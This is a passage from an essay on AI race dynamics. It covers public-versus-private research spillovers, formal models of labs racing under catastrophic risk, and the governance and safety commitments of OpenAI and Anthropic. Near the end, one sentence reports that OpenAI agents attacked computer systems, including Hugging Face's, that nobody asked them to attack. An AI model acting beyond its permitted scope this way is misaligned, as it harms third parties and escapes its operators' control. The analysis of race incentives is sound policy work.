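In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used defense spending to study how government research funding affects private research funding. Military needs can raise a country's research budget in an industry even when the industry's commercial prospects have not improved. Using data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms, they found that government funding increased private funding instead of displacing it.

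The NIH ranks medical grant applications by score and funds them in order until the money runs out, so applications just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in quality. When an unusually large share of a field's borderline applications is funded, the field gets a windfall that is partly luck. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million in NIH funding leads to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of those patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

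The estimate counts all private patents in the affected fields, including those that do not cite the publicly funded work. Any projects that companies dropped because of public competition would have lowered the total. Some displacement may have occurred, but the extra private research outweighed it.

Neither study is about a race between public and private labs. In the defense study, governments paid companies to do the research. Most NIH money supports basic science, which gives companies ideas for drugs that the NIH does not sell. A grant to a university biologist usually doesn't take away a company's reward the way a public lab can if it pursues the same discovery.

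Public research can crowd out private work at one stage and encourage it at the next, as the Human Genome Project did. The project left Celera with little to sell after 2003, and the company turned to developing medical products. But companies working on diagnostic tests needed the sequence as an input, and Williams's results suggest that they and academic researchers did more with a gene once its sequence was free.

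### If finishing sooner is dangerous

Almost everyone in the genome race wanted the sequence as soon as possible. The main technical drawback of rushing was a draft with gaps, which the public project spent nearly three more years filling. An AI lab that cut its safety testing to match a rival's schedule might not be able to finish the tests before the system did harm.

The public project was not trying to make a profit, and its leaders had long put accuracy ahead of speed. They still began to favor speed within months because they thought it mattered who finished first. A safety-motivated lab that feared a rival's victory could do the same.

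The truce of June 2000 offers only limited encouragement. Clinton had told an adviser to get the two sides to work together, and Ari Patrinos, who ran the Energy Department's genome work, brokered the terms in a series of meetings. The terms gave both teams equal credit for drafts that were nearly done. They didn't require either team to slow down, and a slowdown would have been much harder to agree on. By December, even the teams' plan to publish together had collapsed.

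When public research leads companies to do more research of their own, the resulting drug patents are usually beneficial. But if private AI research raises the risk of catastrophe, a public program that leads to more of it also adds to that risk, which a patent count doesn't measure. Public research on safeguards might instead lead to more private work on safeguards. The medical evidence supports this only weakly, because companies build on NIH research to make drugs that patients and insurers will pay for, while the benefits of preventing a catastrophe go mostly to people who are not the lab's customers.

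## Formal models of the AI race: a lab that counts catastrophe instead of consumer surplus

In models of the AI race, the main concern is avoiding a catastrophe rather than lowering prices. A lab can then harm everyone by moving fast, and a rival's success may be a loss if the rival would build a more dangerous system.

### When fear of catastrophe is a reason to race

Suppose a lab cares only about catastrophe. Going faster makes its own work riskier, but it also raises the chance that this lab, and not a more dangerous rival, builds the decisive system. Call the difference between the chance of catastrophe if the rival wins and the chance if the lab itself wins the safety gap. As a simple illustration, the lab should speed up if

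safety gap × gain in its chance of winning > risk added by its own speed

Suppose racing would raise a lab's chance of winning by 0.5 and add 0.03 to the chance of catastrophe. If the safety gap is 0.10, racing prevents 0.05 of risk (0.5 × 0.10), which is more than it adds, so the lab should race. If the gap is 0.05, racing prevents only 0.025, so the lab should hold back.

The lab has to estimate the gap itself, and it may overrate its own safety. If two labs each believe that the other is more dangerous by 0.10, both will race, which may leave their chances of winning unchanged but still adds risk.

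The gain in the chance of winning also depends on how the rival responds. If the rival speeds up, the gain might be 0.2 instead of 0.5, and even a gap of 0.10 would not justify racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point, mostly about countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede there that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that a country's conduct affects its opponent's.

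One payoff table used to describe the case for racing gives a country 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its opponent races. Racing is then better whatever the opponent does. But if the opponent will copy the country's choice, the country gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it should hold back.

### The original model and a mixed version of it

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger can also grow when teams know more about one another.

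Enmity here means how much a team minds another team's success. A team with full enmity considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster, while a team with none doesn't mind who succeeds and cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but a simple race like theirs can illustrate what happens when one lab has full enmity and the other has none.

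Suppose two labs each choose a speed between 0 and 1. A lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed, and if it wins, the chance of a catastrophe equals its speed. A commercial lab maximizes its chance of winning without a catastrophe, while a safety-motivated lab minimizes the overall chance of catastrophe. If the safety-motivated lab's speed is s and the commercial lab's is c, that chance is

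(s² + c²) / (s + c)

The safety-motivated lab's best response is about 0.41c. The commercial lab's best response is √(s² + s) − s.

| Labs | Speeds | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two commercial | 0.33 each | 33% |
| One safety-motivated, one commercial | 0.09 and 0.23 | 19% |
| Two safety-motivated | As slow as possible | Near 0 |

The safety-motivated lab goes slowly but does not stop, because a slow winner is safer than a fast one and it wants some chance of winning. The commercial lab slows down too, since its rival is less likely to beat it. If the safety-motivated lab could commit to a speed first, it would go even more slowly to slow the commercial lab further, since the race is the commercial lab's only reason to hurry in this example.

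Suppose the safety-motivated lab discovers better methods, which cut its risk at any given speed to a third of its rival's. It now has a reason to win, so it matches its rival's speed. The commercial lab responds by speeding up, and both end up at a speed of 0.33. The chance of catastrophe rises from 19 to 22 percent, whereas it would have fallen to 17 percent if both labs had kept their old speeds. The lab's concern for safety still helps, since the chance would be 30 percent if a commercial owner ran the same lab with the same methods.

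### Benevolent preemption

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first circulated in December 2025, gives the name benevolent preemption to racing because one's rivals seem less safe. In the model, two players can each deploy a powerful AI. The leader, who deploys it first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. If the follower gets nothing from a safe system, the expected payoffs are

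Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player chooses between leading and following. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 100 and the prize is worth 20. The leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Each would therefore rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls such cases the suicide region. In this example, it covers prizes between 12.5 and 37.5. If a catastrophe cost 200 instead, the upper limit would rise to 62.5 and the lower limit would stay the same.

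If a player thinks the rival's system has only a 75 percent chance of being safe, the expected loss from following rises from 20 to 25, which is a further reason to lead. Tan calls this difference the saviour premium. It equals D times the safety gap, so a worse potential catastrophe makes the player more eager to deploy. The smallest prize that would tempt the player to go first falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and it falls to zero if the gap is 10 percentage points.

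The size of the catastrophe cancels out only because the model assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will deploy without doing any more safety research. If the rival would wait too, the player in the example would be choosing between losing 14 and losing nothing. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the loss from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. The argument for benevolent preemption is therefore much stronger near the end of a race that nobody can stop than at the beginning.

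Sharing the prize reduces the temptation to go first. If the winner had to give the loser 40 percent, the suicide region in the original example would disappear, and neither player would want to go first unless the two together expected to gain. A safety-motivated lab could also promise to share its winnings. If only one player made that promise, the other would prefer to follow unless the prize was worth more than about 20.8.

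### Why commercial labs accept so little delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates two reasons why commercial labs go too fast. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each spends another 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The race begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time to accumulate before each new stage.

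A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is none, each lab keeps a value of B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. A lab with a chance p of winning maximizes

chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (B + Πp)

Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up each month. A total hazard of 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The central question is how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept the delay.

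If a rule sets the same research share for all three labs, they all arrive later together, so no lab's chance of winning changes. Their only loss comes from waiting longer for the money, which is 0.25 percent a month in the model. The labs should therefore accept another month of delay if it cuts the total hazard by at least 0.0025.

When each lab chooses alone, it ignores the damage that its speed may do to the other two. The hazard externality here covers only harm to other labs, not the rest of humanity. Each lab counts a third of the damage, so the required cut triples to 0.0075.

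The contest for the prize raises it much further. In the calibration, each month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 7.5 percent, and the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. With N labs, the required cut is

N × 0.0025 + 0.075 × (N − 1) × prize's share of total value

With three labs, this is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083, which is 33 times the level under a common rule.

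| Case | Hazard cut needed for one month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, no contest | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race for the prize | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, nearly as much as the common rule. The hazard externality also matters, since the chance would fall to 33 percent if the labs counted all the damage but still competed for the prize. Each problem makes the other worse, because a lab that ignores most of the damage takes more risk for the same prize.

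These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75 percent is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research. If full-speed development instead carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and the other inputs are adjusted to match, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4 percent. Removing the contest alone then achieves 69 percent of the reduction, rather than 91 percent.

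### What one lab's restraint achieves

In Gan's calibration, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

Most of the improvement comes from the lab's own halt. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the model's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent. However, the lab's own chance of winning falls from a third to about 1 percent.

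Gan gives the restrained lab the same objective as its rivals but holds it to a lower speed. A lab that cared only about survival would choose something similar, since it would accept any delay that reduced the hazard, and the danger in this model does not depend on which lab wins. It would have a reason to go faster only if there were also a safety gap.

Rivals do not always slow down in response. When the restraint is small, they slow down if

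Π / B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is below that level. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and with four it must be worth more than eight times as much. The calibration uses three labs and a prize worth exactly three times as much, so a small amount of restraint there has no effect on the rivals' speed.

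When one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Its restraint improves their chances of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if their chances rise from a third towards a half, the contest between them becomes closer and a month's lead is worth more, which is a reason to speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

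A developer's restraint can also fail to reduce risk. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted version crosses an unknown limit. A developer that is stricter than its rivals is less likely to win and makes nobody safer. Every developer with any interest in winning therefore matches the least strict one, and the overall risk depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

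The value of one lab's caution thus depends on where the danger comes from. If each lab's work could cause a separate disaster, a lab that halts its work removes part of the risk. If the danger depends only on the least careful lab, caution at other labs doesn't reduce it unless it changes that lab's behavior.

### One more lab

The models also differ on whether another competitor makes the race more dangerous. The table compares Gan's results with an example from Polborn in which the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and a small technical advantage is very likely to decide the winner.

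| Number of labs | Chance of catastrophe, Gan | Chance of catastrophe, Polborn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 81% | 32% |

In Gan's model, as the number of labs grows, each lab counts a smaller share of the damage and has more rivals from which to take the prize. With four labs, capability research reaches its maximum possible share of 95 percent, so a fifth lab cannot raise it. In Polborn's model, a developer whose restrictions are looser than everyone else's risks its own destruction, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, a slight loosening is also less likely to win the prize. Polborn's result assumes that nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe.

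Gan's figures are calculated with the total hazard at any given speed held constant when a lab joins. This isolates the effect on incentives, but a real entrant would add hazard of its own. If each lab instead keeps the hazard it has in the three-lab case, the formulas imply a chance of catastrophe of about 56 percent with two labs. Adding a third lab that competes like the others raises the chance to about 75 percent, while adding one that does almost no capability research raises it only to about 57 percent.

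Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each expects success to do more harm than good but keeps racing because the others will race anyway. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. With few firms, it can also make development safer because each firm can do more safety work, but beyond the critical number it makes development more dangerous.

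### Publishing capability and safety research

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability research, the labs would slow down to the pace a common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up the others by the same amount, so its share of the benefit from arriving sooner would be no larger than its share of the danger. In the calibration, capability research would fall to 0.06 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

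Easy copying weakens private labs' incentive to do research. In the standard research races this was a problem because it led them to do too little, but here it helps because they would otherwise do too much.

The result requires every lab to publish everything immediately. A delay would give the publisher a head start, and secret research would bring back the contest. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the labs published, and people who might misuse it. It therefore gives little support for a safety-motivated lab publishing its capability research when other labs do not.

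Sharing safety research is less risky, but it does not remove the incentive to race. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs did not change speed, the chance of catastrophe in the calibration would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent. But racing labs would raise capability research from 50 percent to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent. This response makes safeguards less effective than they would be if rivals ignored them, as the rival ignored the polluter's cleanup in the earlier example.

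Gan makes the same argument about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed. If all the labs raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 percent to 25 percent, they would still put the other 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent. It would be 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

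### When two labs can sustain a slower pace

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share for the whole race, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two profit-maximizing firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than capabilities can. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle.

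Suppose that a firm developing at top speed raises its own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent a year. Suppose also that safety research can keep up with development at half that speed, and that going faster brings a constant annual risk of disaster. If both firms race, their profits each grow by 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if both keep to the safe pace.

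If that risk is below 5 percent a year, the firms earn more by racing and cannot sustain the safe pace. If it is above 10 percent, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. Between 5 and 10 percent, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can achieve it alone.

In the middle range, the firms can sustain the safe pace if each threatens to race once the other does. The threat is credible even from a lab that fears catastrophe. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so keeping level with a rival that is already racing adds no danger.

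The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that keeps its best models secret can build a lead before its rival reacts. If models stay secret for too long, firms stop keeping to the safe pace. At higher levels of risk, however, they keep to it no matter how long the delay.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that firms could sustain the safe pace more easily if they counted some of society's losses from a disaster. If both firms in the example cared as much about those losses as about their own lost profits, each would treat a 4 percent annual risk like an 8 percent risk to its profits, which is enough to make the safe pace possible.

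If only one firm cared about society's losses, a 4 percent risk would still lead to racing, because the other firm would prefer to race. At 6 percent, the safety-motivated firm would treat the risk as if it were 12 percent, so it would slow down whenever it was ahead, and permanent racing by both firms would no longer be an equilibrium. Slowing down when it was behind would not reduce the risk. In this model, a safety-motivated lab can therefore reduce the risk only if it is ahead and its rival would also be better off if both slowed down.

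Two profit-seeking firms can also be too slow to deploy AI. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), each firm chooses whether to deploy its AI at once or test it first, and it can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. Both firms may deploy too soon to gain an early lead in the market. But if their technologies are similar and testing reveals little, each may wait to learn from the other's experience, and they may deploy early less often than would serve them best. The model is a better fit for failures that a lab can correct than for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

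### Labs that want different things

Few of these models resemble a mixed oligopoly. Gan's model constrains a lab without changing its objective. Both firms maximize profit in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and in the model by Choi and colleagues. The players in Tan's model can disagree about whose system is safer, but both want to win the prize.

Polborn's developers have different objectives, because some value winning more than others. At one extreme, a developer would accept no increase in the risk of catastrophe to win. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project, who recalled thinking at first that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind." Such a developer has no reason to match a reckless rival, but in this model holding back does not lower the risk.

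*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) also models developers who differ in their concern for safety. In its model, subsidizing a developer who cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes AI development safer, but subsidizing one who cares only somewhat more can often be harmful. Donors and investors who support a lab because it seems a little more careful than the others could therefore do harm.

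Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, study an AI company that values both profit and welfare, much like the public firm in the older literature. They conclude that such a company should price closer to cost than a profit maximizer would, but that one concerned mainly with protecting jobs should at first charge more than the profit-maximizing price. Their welfare measure covers access to AI and disruption to workers but does not include catastrophe.

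No published model appears to cover a private lab that minimizes the risk of catastrophe while competing with profit maximizers. The closest is by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who model a cautious public project entering a race among private firms. The project can improve welfare in some circumstances, even though adding another ordinary firm makes the race riskier. UChicago News reports that such a project would offer a safer route to advanced AI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. A private lab could have the same effect only if its investors let it stay cautious when it fell behind.

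## Observed conduct of AI labs with a safety mission

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim a public purpose and have legal structures meant to protect it from commercial pressure. If those structures don't work, the companies may have a welfare weight near zero.

To work as commitments, these structures must be visible to rivals and hard to reverse. They must also bind the lab when following them costs it money, since even a profit maximizer would keep a promise that cost it nothing.

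### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

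A believable promise of this kind could slow a race, because a leading lab would worry less about losing its lead. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough, and it planned to settle the details case by case. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the Charter's promise to stand aside as a safeguard on the company's incentives, along with a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. In April 2026, it published new principles that left out the promise (Euronews, 2026). The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so a rival could not tell whether the promise still held.

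OpenAI's mission statement has been even easier to change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that the word "safely" eventually disappeared. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, finds the largest cut in the 2024 version, which kept a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity.

The 2025 restructuring created stronger safeguards. A nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under further conditions in a statement by Delaware's attorney general that October, directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. On paper, these rules give the company a welfare weight of 1 on safety questions and a lower weight on everything else. Their effect depends largely on who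 decides whether a question is about safety.

OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so they would be harder to reverse than commitments on a web page. It is less clear whether they would constrain OpenAI when money is at stake. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, OpenAI valued the foundation's endowment at about $130 billion when the company was worth more than $500 billion. Most of that endowment is OpenAI stock, so if halting a release cut the company's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose roughly $13 billion.

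In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team doing this research less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team had never received that share.

### Who controls Anthropic

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market debut. This duty resembles a welfare weight between 0 and 1, but the law doesn't specify the weight. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, although they are the group most likely to want more weight on profit.

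Anthropic has added two protections of its own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9 percent, however many shares they own (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so they can't force the company to put profit first as long as the founders agree with one another. If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public shareholders' vote.

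The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiration date. Each founder also owned about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing, worth roughly $25 billion at the closing price on November 30. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of this wealth, but until they do, the people with the most control over the company have a large financial interest in its growth.

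The trust is a weaker check on the founders than on outside investors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management and act mainly by choosing directors. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, says that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

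Critics have long doubted that the trust could overrule investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, argued that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it and that the company had not published the details. Anthropic's S-1 filing answers some of these doubts. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a writer who often covers the company, concludes that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

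Voting rules don't remove the need for revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. If the company fell far behind, it could miss payments, whatever its directors believed about safety.

### When caution costs money

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed it was leading the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

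This condition has some support in theory. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down reduces the risk only if it is ahead. But the new promise depends on how far ahead Anthropic's managers think they are and how large they think the risk is. Rivals can't check either judgment, so the promise doesn't help them much in predicting what Anthropic will do.

The October filing was no more demanding. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month after the filing, however, Anthropic took several steps alone. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models,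 according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes a third step, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses its most advanced models to improve future ones. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter article *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait does not prove that it has a low welfare weight, because in the race models even a lab that cares only about avoiding catastrophe may go faster when acting alone than under a common rule.

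Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed to the rise, and investors may think caution protects the company's reputation. If the delay benefited shareholders, a profit maximizer might have chosen it too.

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is better evidence that the company will give up money for a principle. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with government contractors. But the dispute was about how customers use AI, and a company can be firm about that while still racing to build more powerful systems.

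### Have rivals copied the safeguards?

If Anthropic disciplines its rivals, they should adopt safeguards they would not otherwise have adopted. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published another in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.

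The order in which labs adopted their safety frameworks is consistent with discipline, but labs were also under outside pressure to adopt them. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the evaluation group now called METR was urging labs to adopt policies like Anthropic's. Either could have led to Anthropic's policy as well as the later frameworks.

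Less careful labs can also influence more careful ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, co-founder Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead.

Outside evaluation spread faster. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and urged governments to require the same of other labs.

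| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei's essay commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators |
| September 29 | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces access for six METR staff |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with METR and three other assessors |
| December 3 | The White House says six companies will hire outside auditors by December 31 |

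The two labs' terms are similar. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), said it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), said it could redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but it had also signed the White House accord and had serious safety failures of its own to answer for. It had worked with outside evaluators for years, and had given METR's predecessor access to GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The dates alone are not enough to tell which of these mattered most.

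In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes one way a lab's safety practices could influence other companies. Amodei recalls asking new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down that this was the reason, and writes that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

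This account is more informative than dates because it gives a reason for rivals to change. But it comes from Amodei, whose strategy it supports, and he does not name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance.

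Hiring can also make a rival less careful. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's safety researchers later followed them. OpenAI may have faced less pressure to be cautious after some of its most worried employees left, just as the Chilean pharmacies faced less pressure to keep prices low after they lost their price-sensitive customers.

### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest case of possible acceleration. Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude that summer but did not release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. Hao and Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that OpenAI's leaders, having heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, told staff to launch one within weeks.

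If that account is right, Anthropic sped up a rival while holding back its own product. The report is better evidence than timing alone because it describes what OpenAI's staff knew and why they hurried. But OpenAI already had the underlying model and might have released a chatbot soon anyway, so the release could have come anywhere from a few weeks to many months earlier than it otherwise would have.

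Later releases are harder to interpret. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released major models within minutes of each other. Neither could have trained a model in response to the other in that time, though one might have moved its launch date. When labs are only a few months apart, most releases will soon be followed by a competitor's, even if the labs ignore each other.

Fundraising presents the same problem. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before its November 2026 stock offering, by Mowshowitz's count, and the offering brought in another $81 billion, the largest amount on record. The Fletcher School reports that OpenAI's value rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to more than $500 billion by the time it restructured. Success at one lab may have persuaded investors to fund the other, but better models would have attracted money to both. Some of Anthropic's investors might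 also have invested in another lab if Anthropic had not existed.

Competition for staff is easy to see but hard to attribute to a safety-motivated lab. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta offered to recruit an engineer from Apple, but neither company began with a mission to make AI safe.

Anthropic's own speed is better documented. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. The estimate only compares Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace, so it does not show whether rivals sped up in response.

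### The case for joining the race and the case against

Amodei argues that a responsible lab at the frontier can make the total risk lower than it would be without that lab. It can publish safety methods that others adopt, attract staff by behaving well, and give the public better information about risks. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which Tan calls benevolent preemption. But Amodei applies a version of the preemption argument to countries, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

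Amodei concedes that the strategy's main difficulty is that being ahead "also accelerates the field," even though a leading lab can do more to raise other labs' standards. Amodei writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He sees this as a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works to some extent for a lab that is not in the lead, so Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic needs to be first.

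The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose each month of lost preparation adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. A lab that brought dangerous AI forward by six months would have to lower that chance by three points through its research and example to offset the added risk. If it brought dangerous AI forward by only two weeks, it would have to lower the chance by a quarter of a point.

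Critics also question Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock offering, and that embedded evaluators have little power unless a government can punish the labs they examine.

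Amodei gives two reasons for calling for a slowdown in 2026 and not earlier. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. That may be true, but the argument also suits Anthropic, which spent those years catching up.

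### Regulatory capture and collusion

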